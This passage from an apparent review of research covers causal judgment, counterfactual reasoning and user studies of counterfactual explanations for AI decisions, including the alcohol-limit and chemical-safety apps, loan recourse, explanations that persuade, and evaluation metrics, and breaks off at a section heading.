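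Icard, Kominsky and Knobe proposed another account that can explain the reversal. In their formula, the strength of a cause is a weighted average of how necessary and how sufficient it was:

$$K = (1 - p) \times \text{necessity} + p \times \text{sufficiency}$$

Here $p$ is how often people imagine the cause happening. Necessity is 1 if the effect would not have happened without the cause, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in cases where neither happened. If $p$ is the event's probability, the two accounts rank the draws in the same order.

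| Rule of the game | Draw | Correlation with winning | Icard and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours needed | Green (0.1) | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Both colours needed | Blue (0.9) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Either colour enough | Green (0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either colour enough | Blue (0.9) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Quillien and Lucas therefore looked for cases where the accounts disagree. In one game, a player drew from four boxes and needed three coloured balls to win. Two boxes had 1 coloured ball in 10 and two had 9 in 10. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary to win. The first part of Icard and colleagues' formula is then zero, and the formula predicts that the likelier draws will seem more important. But 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.35 for the likely draws.

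Another game shows that people take what actually happened into account when they imagine alternatives. The player drew one ball from each of three boxes and needed two coloured balls to win. Each box held 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 were coloured. When all three balls drawn were coloured, people gave the draw from the middle box the highest causal rating, 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the least likely draw, from the box with one coloured ball. When the ball from the box with 19 coloured ones was black and the player won with the other two, the least likely draw got 7.65 and the middle one 6.36. The probabilities were the same in both cases, so the ratings should not have changed if people had imagined every draw afresh.

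In Quillien and Lucas's full account, people therefore keep each event as it actually was with probability $s$ and redraw it otherwise. A value of 0.73 best fitted their experiments. With that value, the correlations in the two-box game are 0.95 for green and 0.28 for blue when both are needed, and 0.14 for green and 0.49 for blue when either is enough, so the reversal remains. The table shows how closely each account's predictions correlated with people's average ratings in three of their studies.

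| Study | Full account ($s$ = 0.73) | Every event redrawn | Icard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | **0.99** | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Three boxes, two colours needed | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.98** |
| Pinball | **0.91** | 0.08 | 0.81 |

The evidence is strong against redrawing everything but weaker against Icard and colleagues' account, because that account did best in one of the studies and each correlation rests on only five or eight average ratings. The results also bear on the billiard experiment, because if people relied only on predictions they had made before the event, what actually happened should not have changed the alternatives they imagined.

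Singling out causes this way may be useful because it identifies what is likely to matter again. In *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, Quillien and Barlev (2022) asked Americans how much each state Joe Biden won had caused his victory in 2020, and the sampling account predicted their answers from election forecasts. Someone who hears that Biden won because of Pennsylvania learns that the state might be decisive next time.

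### When "if only" and "because" pick different events

People often focus on different events when they think "if only" than when they think "because", which one might not expect if they judge causes by imagining alternatives. Mandel and Lehman used a story like the one about Mr Jones, in which a drunk driver swerves into a man on an unusual route home. Byrne reports that people again tend to imagine the man taking his regular route, but say that the drunk driver caused the crash.

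Deighan and Byrne found a similar difference with the story of the woman who picks the envelope with the harder multiplication problem and fails to win the chocolates. Participants who completed her explanation "It wouldn't have happened if..." mostly wrote about choosing the other envelope, which was under her control. Those who completed "It happened because..." just as often mentioned things outside her control, such as the 30-second limit, the lack of pen and paper, or her poor mathematics.

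Byrne argues that people think of the same possibilities when they explain what happened as when they explain what could have happened instead, but choose from them differently. They look for a strong cause that goes together with the outcome in the first case, and for something they can easily change in the second, often a background condition that made the outcome possible. The other envelope is a ready-made replacement for the one she chose, whereas nothing in the story suggests a longer time limit.

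Pluralists offer another explanation, that people have more than one concept of cause. People may identify some causes, such as the man's route, by asking what difference they made, and others, such as the swerving car, by noticing a transfer of force or energy. In the psychologist Phillip Wolff's theory of forces, for example, if fans blow a toy boat off course and into a cone, the directions of the forces explain why people say the fans caused the boat to hit it, without any imagined alternative.

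Experiments on the role of physical contact have had mixed results. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe studies by Shultz in which a plausible mechanism strongly affected people's causal judgments, while the timing of events had little effect. But in Chang's experiments, someone either pushed a toy train or opened a gate in its way, and the train then knocked down a house of cards. Only pushing transferred force to the train, yet people considered both actions equally causal. They gave lower causal ratings when another train would have knocked the cards down anyway.

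In Quillien and Lucas's pinball study, even an object that never touched the ball affected people's causal ratings. One flipper sent the ball left or right, and a second sent it into a bucket. A third flipper stood on the side where the ball didn't go. People gave the first flipper an average causal rating of 7.11 if the third pointed away from a bucket, but only 4.95 if it pointed towards one, because the ball would then have gone into a bucket whichever way the first flipper sent it. The envelope story is also hard to reconcile with the pluralist explanation, because a time limit doesn't transfer force to anything.

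The crash story doesn't require a second concept of cause either. Suppose the man takes the unusual route one day in ten, and a drunk driver swerves across that road one day in a hundred. Across many imagined days, the correlation with a crash is about 0.31 for the drunk driver and 0.09 for the route. The sampling account therefore predicts that people will name the driver as the cause, even though the route is easier to change in imagination. These odds are invented, and different odds could change the result.

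Whether people see something as a cause can also depend on which alternatives were available. In a study that Byrne describes, a runner with a minor ankle injury takes a legal painkiller, suffers fatigue as a side effect and loses a race by milliseconds. People considered the painkiller more of a cause of the loss if another painkiller without side effects was available than if the other one would have had the same side effects. The drug and its effects were the same in both versions, so a theory based only on what physically happened could not explain the difference.

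### Do people reason back from effects to causes?

In most of these studies, people imagine a cause changing and work out its effects. They can also backtrack, imagining a different effect and working out what must have led to it. Lucas and Kemp (2015) give the example of someone who cooks bacon and sets off a smoke alarm. If the alarm had not gone off, would she still have cooked the bacon? Someone who backtracks may say no, while someone who imagines an intervention on the alarm will say yes.

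Lucas and Kemp's model can represent both kinds of reasoning, and Quillien and Lucas took from it the idea that people keep some facts and redraw others. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues work through the bacon example with invented probabilities in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. If we know only that the alarm is silent, the probability that someone cooked bacon is 0.25. Suppose instead that someone cooked bacon and the alarm went off. If we then imagine the alarm silent and reason back to its causes, keeping half the weight on what actually happened, the probability is 0.39. If we imagine intervening on the alarm alone, the probability stays at 1.

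Rehder and colleagues then tested 47 students on a network of four hormones in mice, in which A usually causes B, and either B or C can cause D. The students learned which hormones a particular mouse had and then answered questions such as how likely A would have been if B "had been observed to be absent instead of present". A model that did not use the information about the actual mouse fitted their answers worst. Lucas and Kemp's model, or a new variant based on a limited number of mental samples, gave the best fit for about 70% of the students, though no model predicted the full range of answers.

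This shows that what actually happened still influences people when they backtrack. It doesn't show how often they backtrack without prompting, because the phrase "observed to be absent" encourages them to ask why B was absent. People also switched between the two kinds of reasoning in experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite. Together, these findings suggest that the wording and context of a counterfactual can affect how people understand it.

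### Explanations that convey causes

Applicants may interpret a lender's explanation differently when it mentions something that is itself an effect, such as a credit score. Told "With a higher credit score you would have been approved," one applicant may imagine only a different number, while another may imagine years of paying her bills on time.

A counterfactual may also leave unclear how the causes combine. "With an income of £40,000 and a debt of £5,000 you would have been approved" is true at both the original bank and the strict one. At the original bank, either change would have been enough, while at the strict bank the applicant needed both. The strict bank would have to add that her income and her debt were each enough for a refusal to convey the causes. Naming both as causes may not make this clear. *Plural Causes* (2026) found that people's judgments of whether "A and B" caused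 something were not simple combinations of their judgments about A and B.

The closest counterfactual also doesn't necessarily change the feature that people would call the cause. Suppose 90% of applicants earn less than £40,000, 10% owe more than £5,000, and the two are unrelated. If a bank refuses only people with both problems, the sampling account predicts that people will mostly blame the debt, because it is the rarer problem. If either problem is enough for a refusal, it predicts that they will mostly blame the low income. The usual distance formulas don't account for this.

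If an easily imagined alternative makes something seem more of a cause, as the painkiller study suggests, a bank that mentions only a lower debt may also lead the applicant to blame her debt more than her income. To avoid this, the bank could give the causes in a "because" sentence and use the counterfactual for advice: "We refused you because your debt was too high for your income. With the same income and a debt of £5,000, we would have approved you."

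## Do counterfactual explanations help people understand a model, and can they mislead?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do, and most experiments on explanations rely on this idea. Participants first see a series of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation. They then predict the model's decisions on new cases, without explanations. Their accuracy is an objective measure of how much they learned. Participants also give subjective ratings of how helpful or satisfying the explanations were, or how much they trust the model. Researchers give different groups different kinds of explanation and compare the results.

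Most papers on counterfactual explanations don't test them with users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers in which only 21% included any user testing.

### Predicting an app's decisions

Warren and colleagues used a simulated app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features: weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time, and whether the stomach is full or empty. The 127 participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the right answer after each one. A counterfactual group also learned, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A causal group read "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a third group read only "John is over the limit". Everyone then judged 40 new cases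 without feedback. The table shows average accuracy over both sets of cases and ratings on two scales from 8 to 40.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group beat the group without explanations by 4.6 percentage points, or about two cases in 40. The paper reports this effect as 0.22 standard deviations, but its standard deviations of about 8 points would imply nearly 0.6. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

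Even the larger figure is modest given how much more information the counterfactual group had. Each counterfactual is in effect another case with its answer (3 units, under the limit), so this group saw the answers to 80 cases in the first half, while the others saw 40. Results from other studies are mixed. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Dai and colleagues in which people did equally well with counterfactuals and with plain descriptions.

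*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the two kinds of explanation in four experiments, none of which had a group without explanations. Participants saw 16 cases, rated the helpfulness of each explanation from 1 to 5, and then judged 16 new cases. About half the participants used SafeLimit, and the rest used ChemSafe, a fictional app that predicts whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe's cases were the SafeLimit cases with new labels, so weight became "occupational exposure limit" and units of alcohol became pH. Participants knew something about SafeLimit's subject but very little about ChemSafe's.

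The explanations contained no exact figures. A typical counterfactual was that Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the matching causal explanation was that she was under it "because she drank few units of alcohol". The comparison is fairer than the earlier one because the counterfactuals no longer provide an extra case. The table shows how often participants' answers agreed with the app's decisions, where guessing would give 50%.

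| Experiment | People | Participants' task | App's decisions | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app's decision | Correct | 66% | 56% |
| 2 | 173 | Make their own decision | Correct | 63% | 57% |
| 3a | 184 | Predict the app's decision | Reversed | 42% | 52% |
| 3b | 186 | Make their own decision | Reversed | 43% | 53% |

In Experiment 1, participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.11, which falls between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.06) and a large one (0.14). But the counterfactual and causal groups predicted the app's decisions equally well and with equal confidence.

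Familiarity with the subject affected accuracy more, with a partial eta squared of 0.14. Participants who judged chemicals got only about one more case in 16 right than they would have by guessing, so they can't have learned much from either kind of explanation. Those who judged drivers did better, but they may have already known that drinking more, or drinking on an empty stomach, puts people over the limit.

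### Why people prefer counterfactuals

Warren and colleagues found the same gap between subjective and objective measures. Their counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group by 0.76 standard deviations and more trusting by 0.88, but its predictions were not significantly better. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation people like but learn little from could lead them to trust a program they don't understand.

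However, people who got counterfactual explanations did not give significantly higher ratings than people who got no explanation. Causal explanations got the lowest ratings, perhaps because "he drank 4 units" repeats a number from the screen without showing why 4 is too many. People may dislike this kind of causal explanation more than they like counterfactuals. If so, counterfactuals are no more likely to create unearned trust than a decision with no explanation.

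Preferences may also depend on the audience. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of clinical scenarios in which doctors and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Satisfaction is again a subjective measure, so this doesn't show that counterfactual explanations would help patients understand a diagnosis better.

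### Making one's own decisions

In Experiment 2, Celar and Byrne asked participants to imagine that each new case described them, and to decide whether they would be willing to drive or handle the chemical. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the app's. This time the counterfactual group was more accurate than the causal group, though the effect was small (partial eta squared = 0.03). Participants again rated counterfactuals as somewhat more helpful, but the difference fell just short of significance. Celar and Byrne suggest that the two possibilities a counterfactual brings to mind are more useful to people deciding for themselves than to people predicting someone else's decision.

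The advantage of counterfactuals depended on the app's verdict. The counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate when the verdict was "under the limit" or "safe", but the causal group was about 8 points more accurate when it was "over the limit" or "not safe". Both figures are estimated from the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals. With eight cases of each type, the overall advantage of counterfactuals was only about 3.5 points, or half a case in 16. Celar and Byrne think explanations work better when they mention the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when the driver was under the limit ("would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation does it when the driver was over.

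The figures also support a more worrying interpretation. The accurate decision is to drive in a safe case and not to drive in an unsafe one, so the counterfactual group was more willing to drive in both, by about 15 points when the app's verdict was favourable and about 8 points when it wasn't. Most of the difference between the groups was this greater willingness to drive, and only a small part was a better ability to tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Driving while over the limit is a much worse mistake than calling a taxi unnecessarily, so an explanation with this effect could do harm while raising average accuracy.

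### Numbers and categories

Some features are easier to learn about than others, whatever the explanation. Warren and colleagues compared the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, with the three numerical ones. In the second half of their experiment, participants were more accurate when they had to consider a categorical feature. They improved from the first half to the second only on the categorical features, by 0.5 standard deviations for gender and 0.39 for stomach fullness.

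This pattern did not differ significantly between the groups, one of which had no explanations, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals work better with categories. The number of possible values seems a more likely reason. Gender had two values in these cases, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60, and accuracy fell as the number of values rose.

Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" easier to understand than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6. But if the bank told our applicant only to bring her debt down from "high" to "moderate", she might understand the explanation and still not know how much to pay off.

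### Giving people control over the explanation

People might learn more if they could ask for the counterfactuals that interest them. Suffian and colleagues tested such explanations in a game where players choose leaves from five plants to feed an alien. A model predicts whether the diet is healthy, using a hidden rule that depends on three of the plants. Players in two groups set limits on the leaves they were willing to use. If they couldn't find a healthy diet, a Help button gave them a counterfactual within those limits. One group's counterfactuals came from DiCE, the method that searches for diverse sets, and the other's from UFCE, a method built around users' preferences. A control group had no Help button.

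Among the 70 players in the analysis, both groups that received explanations scored higher than the control group. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the button supplied solutions during the game. A survey afterwards provides better evidence, since the players who had received explanations were more accurate about which plants mattered. However, they trusted the model's predictions no more than the control group did.

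The UFCE group scored higher in the game than the DiCE group but was no better at identifying the important plants. The two groups differed on only one of eight satisfaction questions. Both groups could set limits, so the study doesn't show whether setting them helped.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of control more directly. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model used five unnamed features, only three of which affected its output. Everyone could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings. For a second group, the computer randomly changed how readily each feature could vary and sometimes excluded a feature. The third group controlled these settings with sliders.

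| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | **4.27** | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | **10.09** | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | **7.90** | 12.76 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they scored about the same on the test, were more frustrated, and rated their own understanding lower. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the students with fixed settings overestimated how well they understood the model, as people often do with complex systems. The sliders may also have made the other students more aware of what they didn't know. Since the model was simple and every group scored well, any benefit from control would have been hard to detect on the test.

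### When the program is wrong

In Experiments 3a and 3b, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and altered the explanations to match, so a participant might read that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. Participants who judged alcohol cases rated these explanations much less helpful than those who judged chemical cases did (partial η² = 0.34 and 0.40). Counterfactual and causal explanations did not differ significantly in helpfulness or in their effect on accuracy.

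Participants noticed something was wrong, but they did not learn how the app worked. In Experiment 3a, which asked them only to predict the app's decisions, they scored 42% on the alcohol cases. Anyone who had learned the app's reversed logic would have scored well above 50%. After reading 16 explanations that got the effects of alcohol backwards, participants still expected the app to decide as they would have. They were also more confident about these predictions than other participants were about theirs for chemicals. Explanations may therefore do little to correct people's expectations of a model when those expectations come from their own knowledge of the subject.

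The chemical cases are closer to a loan application, where the applicant has no independent way of knowing how a bank should weigh income against debt. Participants who had nothing to check the explanations against found the wrong ones more acceptable. Celar and Byrne acknowledge that no company would sell an app that was always wrong. An app that made one mistake in 20 would be more realistic, and its mistakes would probably be harder to notice.

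### Mistaking a model's patterns for causes

The difference between what is true of a model and what is true of the world matters even more when the model only makes predictions. The bank's model makes the decision that the applicant cares about, but changing a model's prediction of someone's salary doesn't change what the person earns.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, studied this in two experiments with 364 people. Participants considered nine factors when advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some were likely causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, and some were likely effects, such as renting a penthouse. Others seemed irrelevant, such as owning an office plant.

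One group saw only the factors. A second group was also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group got this prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Tešić and Hahn invented these explanations for the experiment. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 to what extent they would expect employees with that feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of increasing his salary.

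In the first experiment, which had 93 participants, those who saw counterfactuals recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups, but their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The counterfactuals had apparently changed what people thought Tom should do without changing how well they thought each factor predicted salary. The increase came from recommendations about factors that were not obvious causes. Recommendations about education and choosing between the public and private sectors were already high and didn't change significantly. The overall effect was small, with an eta squared of 0.03.

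The second experiment repeated the test with 271 people and warned half of them that AI systems learn correlations, which do not show that a factor causes a higher salary. For people who saw counterfactuals, the warning added that the explanations were also about correlations. The warning lowered this group's recommendations to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction. It had no significant effect on any other group or question. Participants saw the warning on a separate page and again before they answered questions about the factors, so it was more prominent than most real warnings.

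Tešić and Hahn reasonably treat willingness to recommend an action as a measure of causal belief. Few people would tell Tom to rent a penthouse to increase his salary unless they thought it might work, and for some factors the question told them to assume he could afford it. The measure is also supported by the finding that a warning specifically about causes reduced the recommendations but left expectations about who earns more largely unchanged.

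But people can recommend something without believing that it works. An office plant costs little, so someone who saw only a slim chance of a benefit might still suggest one. Participants might also have taken the explanations as tips. In the story, they had found the system while looking for ways to help Tom, and people usually assume that an answer is relevant to what they need. If so, the warning may have worked by discouraging them from treating the explanations as advice. A more direct test would be to ask whether salaries would rise if a company gave every employee an office plant. Tom would waste his money either way, but the remedy might differ. A bank or employer could correct a false causal belief with information about causes, but if people mistake an explanation for advice, it could state what the explanation is for.

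### Is it good for an explanation to persuade?

Byrne describes experiments with Dai and colleagues on whether counterfactuals can persuade people to accept an AI system's choice. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as lives lost. The system then recommended the programme that participants had not chosen.

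Only about a fifth to a quarter of the participants who had made the typical choice switched. About a third to nearly a half switched when the recommendation came with a counterfactual, such as that past outcomes would have been worse with the other programme. This approached the half who switched when a human expert disagreed with them. A causal explanation, that past outcomes had been good because of the recommended programme, did not seem to have the same effect.

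These counterfactuals described what would have happened to patients, whereas those in the alcohol experiments described what would have changed the app's output. These are therefore relevant evidence for choosing a programme, if they are true. But participants couldn't check them, because nobody can observe how past cases would have turned out under the other programme.

The experiments can't show whether switching was wise, because both programmes save 200 people on average. In most real decisions, one option is better. Suppose there are two options and a person disagrees with an AI system, so exactly one of them is right. Let $q$ be the share of such disagreements in which the system is right, and let $s$ be the increase in switching that an explanation causes. If the explanation is equally persuasive whether the system is right or wrong, people's accuracy in these cases changes by

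$$s\,q - s\,(1 - q) = s\,(2q - 1)$$

If an extra 20% of people switch to the system's answer when they disagree with it, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points if the system is right in 70% of disagreements and falls by 4 points if it is right in only 40%. Persuasiveness is therefore useful only if the system is usually right when people disagree with it. A better explanation would persuade people more often when the system is right than when it is wrong.

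There is some evidence that explanations can fail this standard. Warren and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which a simulated app recommended insulin doses. Contrastive explanations did not help people predict the app's advice, and people tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Yet those given contrastive rules as explanations felt they understood the system better.

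Timing may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Language models' explanations influenced doctors particularly strongly when shown first. This research was about AI explanations in general, but it suggests asking people to reach their own judgement before they see a counterfactual. That precaution has limits, because up to nearly half of the participants in the disease experiments changed a choice they had already made.

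## Do the standard criteria pick the explanations that people find good?

Researchers usually compare methods for generating counterfactuals by using formulas to score properties such as proximity and sparsity. A good score helps a refused applicant only if the counterfactuals that score well are the ones people find useful, and few researchers have checked whether this is true.

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 117 papers and found user studies in 36 of them (31%). Warren and colleagues cite a figure of 21%, which covers only the papers that tested a particular method. Many of the other studies compared giving users counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, so they can't show which kind of counterfactual is better. Of 100 papers that proposed a method, only 7 compared methods in tests with users.

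In a newer count covering all of explainable AI, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers, of which 128 (0.7%) tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not for "user study", a term many researchers use for such experiments. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would still be only 7%. Some of the 128 papers relied on two or three experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

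The gap also affects recourse. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had yet seriously benchmarked, by computation or with people, the formulas that estimate how much effort a recommendation requires.

### Experiments that vary one property

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested proximity against plausibility in an alien-feeding game like the one that Suffian and colleagues used. Players chose leaves to feed a pack of aliens, which grew or shrank depending on the choice. After every second round, the game showed players a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the better choice closest to their own. The other group saw only choices that appeared in the model's training data, a common way to guarantee plausibility.

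In Kuhl and colleagues' analysis of 74 players, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds than those who saw plausible ones. The researchers had expected plausible counterfactuals to work better, because they would gradually show players what the data looked like. The effect over the whole game was small (partial eta squared = 0.03). The pack's size also multiplied from round to round, so a few good choices could make a large difference by the end.

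The closest counterfactuals helped people play the game better, but there is no sign that they improved understanding. Players shown the closest counterfactuals and players shown plausible ones were about equally good at identifying which plants mattered, and they rated the explanations about equally. The result may also depend on the subject. Players could not recognise a plausible alien diet because nobody knows what a normal one is, whereas a loan applicant has some idea of which incomes and debts are realistic. The plausible counterfactuals also differed more from the players' own choices, which may have made it harder to see which change mattered.

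In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) used a later version of the game and varied whether the counterfactuals described better or worse outcomes. They assigned 161 people to four groups, which saw a better choice, a worse choice, one of each, or no explanation. The group that saw better choices did best, and from the fourth round it was ahead of the group without explanations. Players who saw one of each came next. Those who saw only worse choices did no better than those without explanations.

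Kuhl and colleagues suggest that an explanation works best when it matches the person's goal, which here was to improve. A simpler reason is that players can copy a better choice in the next round, while seeing a worse one rules out only one of many options. Questions after the game are a fairer test of understanding. Of 10 judgments about which plants mattered, people shown better choices got 6.6 right on average, and people shown worse ones got 5.2. But people shown no explanations averaged 6.7, perhaps because the analysis left out anyone who answered "I do not know". The groups again did not differ significantly in how they rated their experience.

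None of the standard formulas measures whether a counterfactual describes a better or a worse outcome, although in the game this had a larger effect than the choice between close and plausible counterfactuals.

*One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, by Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, reports a questionnaire that gives actionability some support. Participants chose which of two counterfactuals was more useful, one that changed a direct cause or one that changed an indirect cause that a person could control. For example, they compared "You would not have heartburn if you had less stomach acid" with "...if you ate a banana". The 49 people with valid answers also ranked the causes by how easy they were to change, and the analysis used these rankings to judge which option was more actionable for each person. They chose the more actionable option in 402 of 637 answers (63%).

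The preference was strongest for heartburn (70%) and weakest for a loan (57%), where it was not statistically significant. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because the test treated all 637 answers as independent although each person gave 13. The counterfactuals were also about causes in the world, so the results don't show what people want to know about a model.

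Keane and colleagues describe a series of studies by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes as much better than those with one. A method that maximises sparsity by minimising the number of changes would therefore often pick an explanation that people like less. People may prefer two or three changes partly because a single change leaves out causes they expect to hear about.

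### Do people choose the closest option?

Most recourse methods assume that people will accept and act on the recommendation that requires the smallest change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 people and found that the size of the change (its "distance") did not correlate with whether people accepted a recommendation. However, people were most willing to act on recommendations at the smallest distance, so the closest option may still have some appeal.

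In a pilot study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 people imagined 20 refused loan applications and picked the more acceptable of two counterfactuals for each. They chose the closer option about 63% of the time and the option with fewer changes about 69% of the time. The researchers had also tried to improve on plain distance by giving each feature a fixed weight for how hard they thought it was to change, but people chose the option that was closer by this weighted measure only 36% of the time.

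The figures of 63% and 36% are one result. Choudhury and colleagues used only pairs in which plain distance favoured one option and the fixed weights favoured the other, so every choice that agreed with one measure disagreed with the other. People might have picked the closer option more often in the pairs where the two measures agreed, which the pilot left out, so 63% is not a general success rate for proximity. The pilot does show that weighting distance by the researchers' guesses about difficulty matched people's choices less often than using no weights.

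The participants' comments suggest why. One person would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, a preference the fixed weights did not reflect. Participants also disagreed with each other when ranking the five features, with one putting credit score second and another putting it last.

A second study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. In the first of two interviews, 41 people made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals. Choudhury and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices, which gives each feature a strength $\beta$ and assumes that a person prefers changing feature $i$ to changing feature $j$ with probability

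$$\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

A feature that someone readily changes gets a high $\beta$ and therefore a low weight in the distance. In the second interview, the same people chose between the counterfactual that was closest by plain distance and one that was closer by their own weights. They chose the personalised one 80% of the time.

If our applicant finds it three times as hard to pay off £1,000 as to earn another £1,000, weighting the changes by their difficulty for her would switch her closest counterfactual from one with less debt to one with more income. The bank could not have worked out this preference from her application form or from data on other applicants.

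The interviews also suggest that people have limits beyond which they reject an option. One participant said they could not realistically increase their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Another ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. But people didn't care whether a target was a round number, and chose rounded and exact figures about equally often.

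Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights into a model that discards unacceptable options, then picks the closest remaining one by the person's own weights. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84%), but these came from the same interviews that had inspired the model. Many participants were recruited through university mailing lists or personal contacts. All the choices were also hypothetical, and someone who says she would rather earn more than borrow less may choose differently when she has to ask for a pay rise.

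### What people's ratings depend on

When people rate whole explanations, the properties they value most resemble actionability and validity. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to each rate 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Algorithms generated the counterfactuals, but the researchers edited some to get a wide range of good and bad examples.

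A follow-up study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), predicted satisfaction from the other seven ratings, using the 196 people who passed its quality checks. The last column of the table gives the change in satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 6, associated with a one-point increase in each quality when the other six stayed the same.

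| Quality | What people rated | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome | **0.36** |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes were realistic to carry out | **0.36** |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation was sufficient | 0.17 |
| Complexity | From too simple to too complex | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether the parts fitted together | 0.07 |
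| Fairness | Whether it was unbiased and avoided sensitive features | 0.02 |
| Understandability | Whether the wording was clear | −0.07 |

Together, the seven ratings accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five still accounted for 58%.

"Trust" here means confidence in the suggested change, not in the model, so it amounts to people's own guess at validity. They had to base this guess on what they knew about the world. In one scenario, a woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants could judge whether a degree tends to raise pay, but not whether it would change the prediction of a model they had never seen.

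The separate effects in the table are less certain than they look because each person rated each explanation on all eight scales, and most of the ratings rose and fell together. Someone who disliked an explanation may have marked it down on everything. Domnich and colleagues think that people mostly form a single overall impression, with complexity partly separate from it. The edited examples may also have strengthened the correlations, since people are unlikely to be satisfied with impossible advice, such as becoming younger.

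The follow-up also reports that people with medical backgrounds or machine learning experience rated explanations differently from others. This evidence is weak, because neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six characteristics.

Since surveys are slow and expensive, Domnich and colleagues also tried to replace the participants with language models. The models had to classify the average rating of each quality as low, medium or high, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4 reached 63% without extra training. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, reached 85% after training on some of the ratings, but its training data included other ratings of the same explanations. On explanations that were not in its training data, its accuracy was 81%.

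Accuracy on new explanations was 88% for satisfaction but 50% for trust, and training had not improved accuracy for trust. The test used six explanations, so these figures are rough. Newer language models would probably do better, but even a perfect prediction of people's ratings would not show that an explanation was true or that anyone had learned from it. A program that predicts ratings is given only the text of the explanation. It would give "with a debt of 6 you would have been approved" the same rating whatever threshold the bank used, even though the statement is false for our applicant. Developers who used such a program to choose between methods could end up with explanations that only sound right.

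### Comparing the formulas with the ratings

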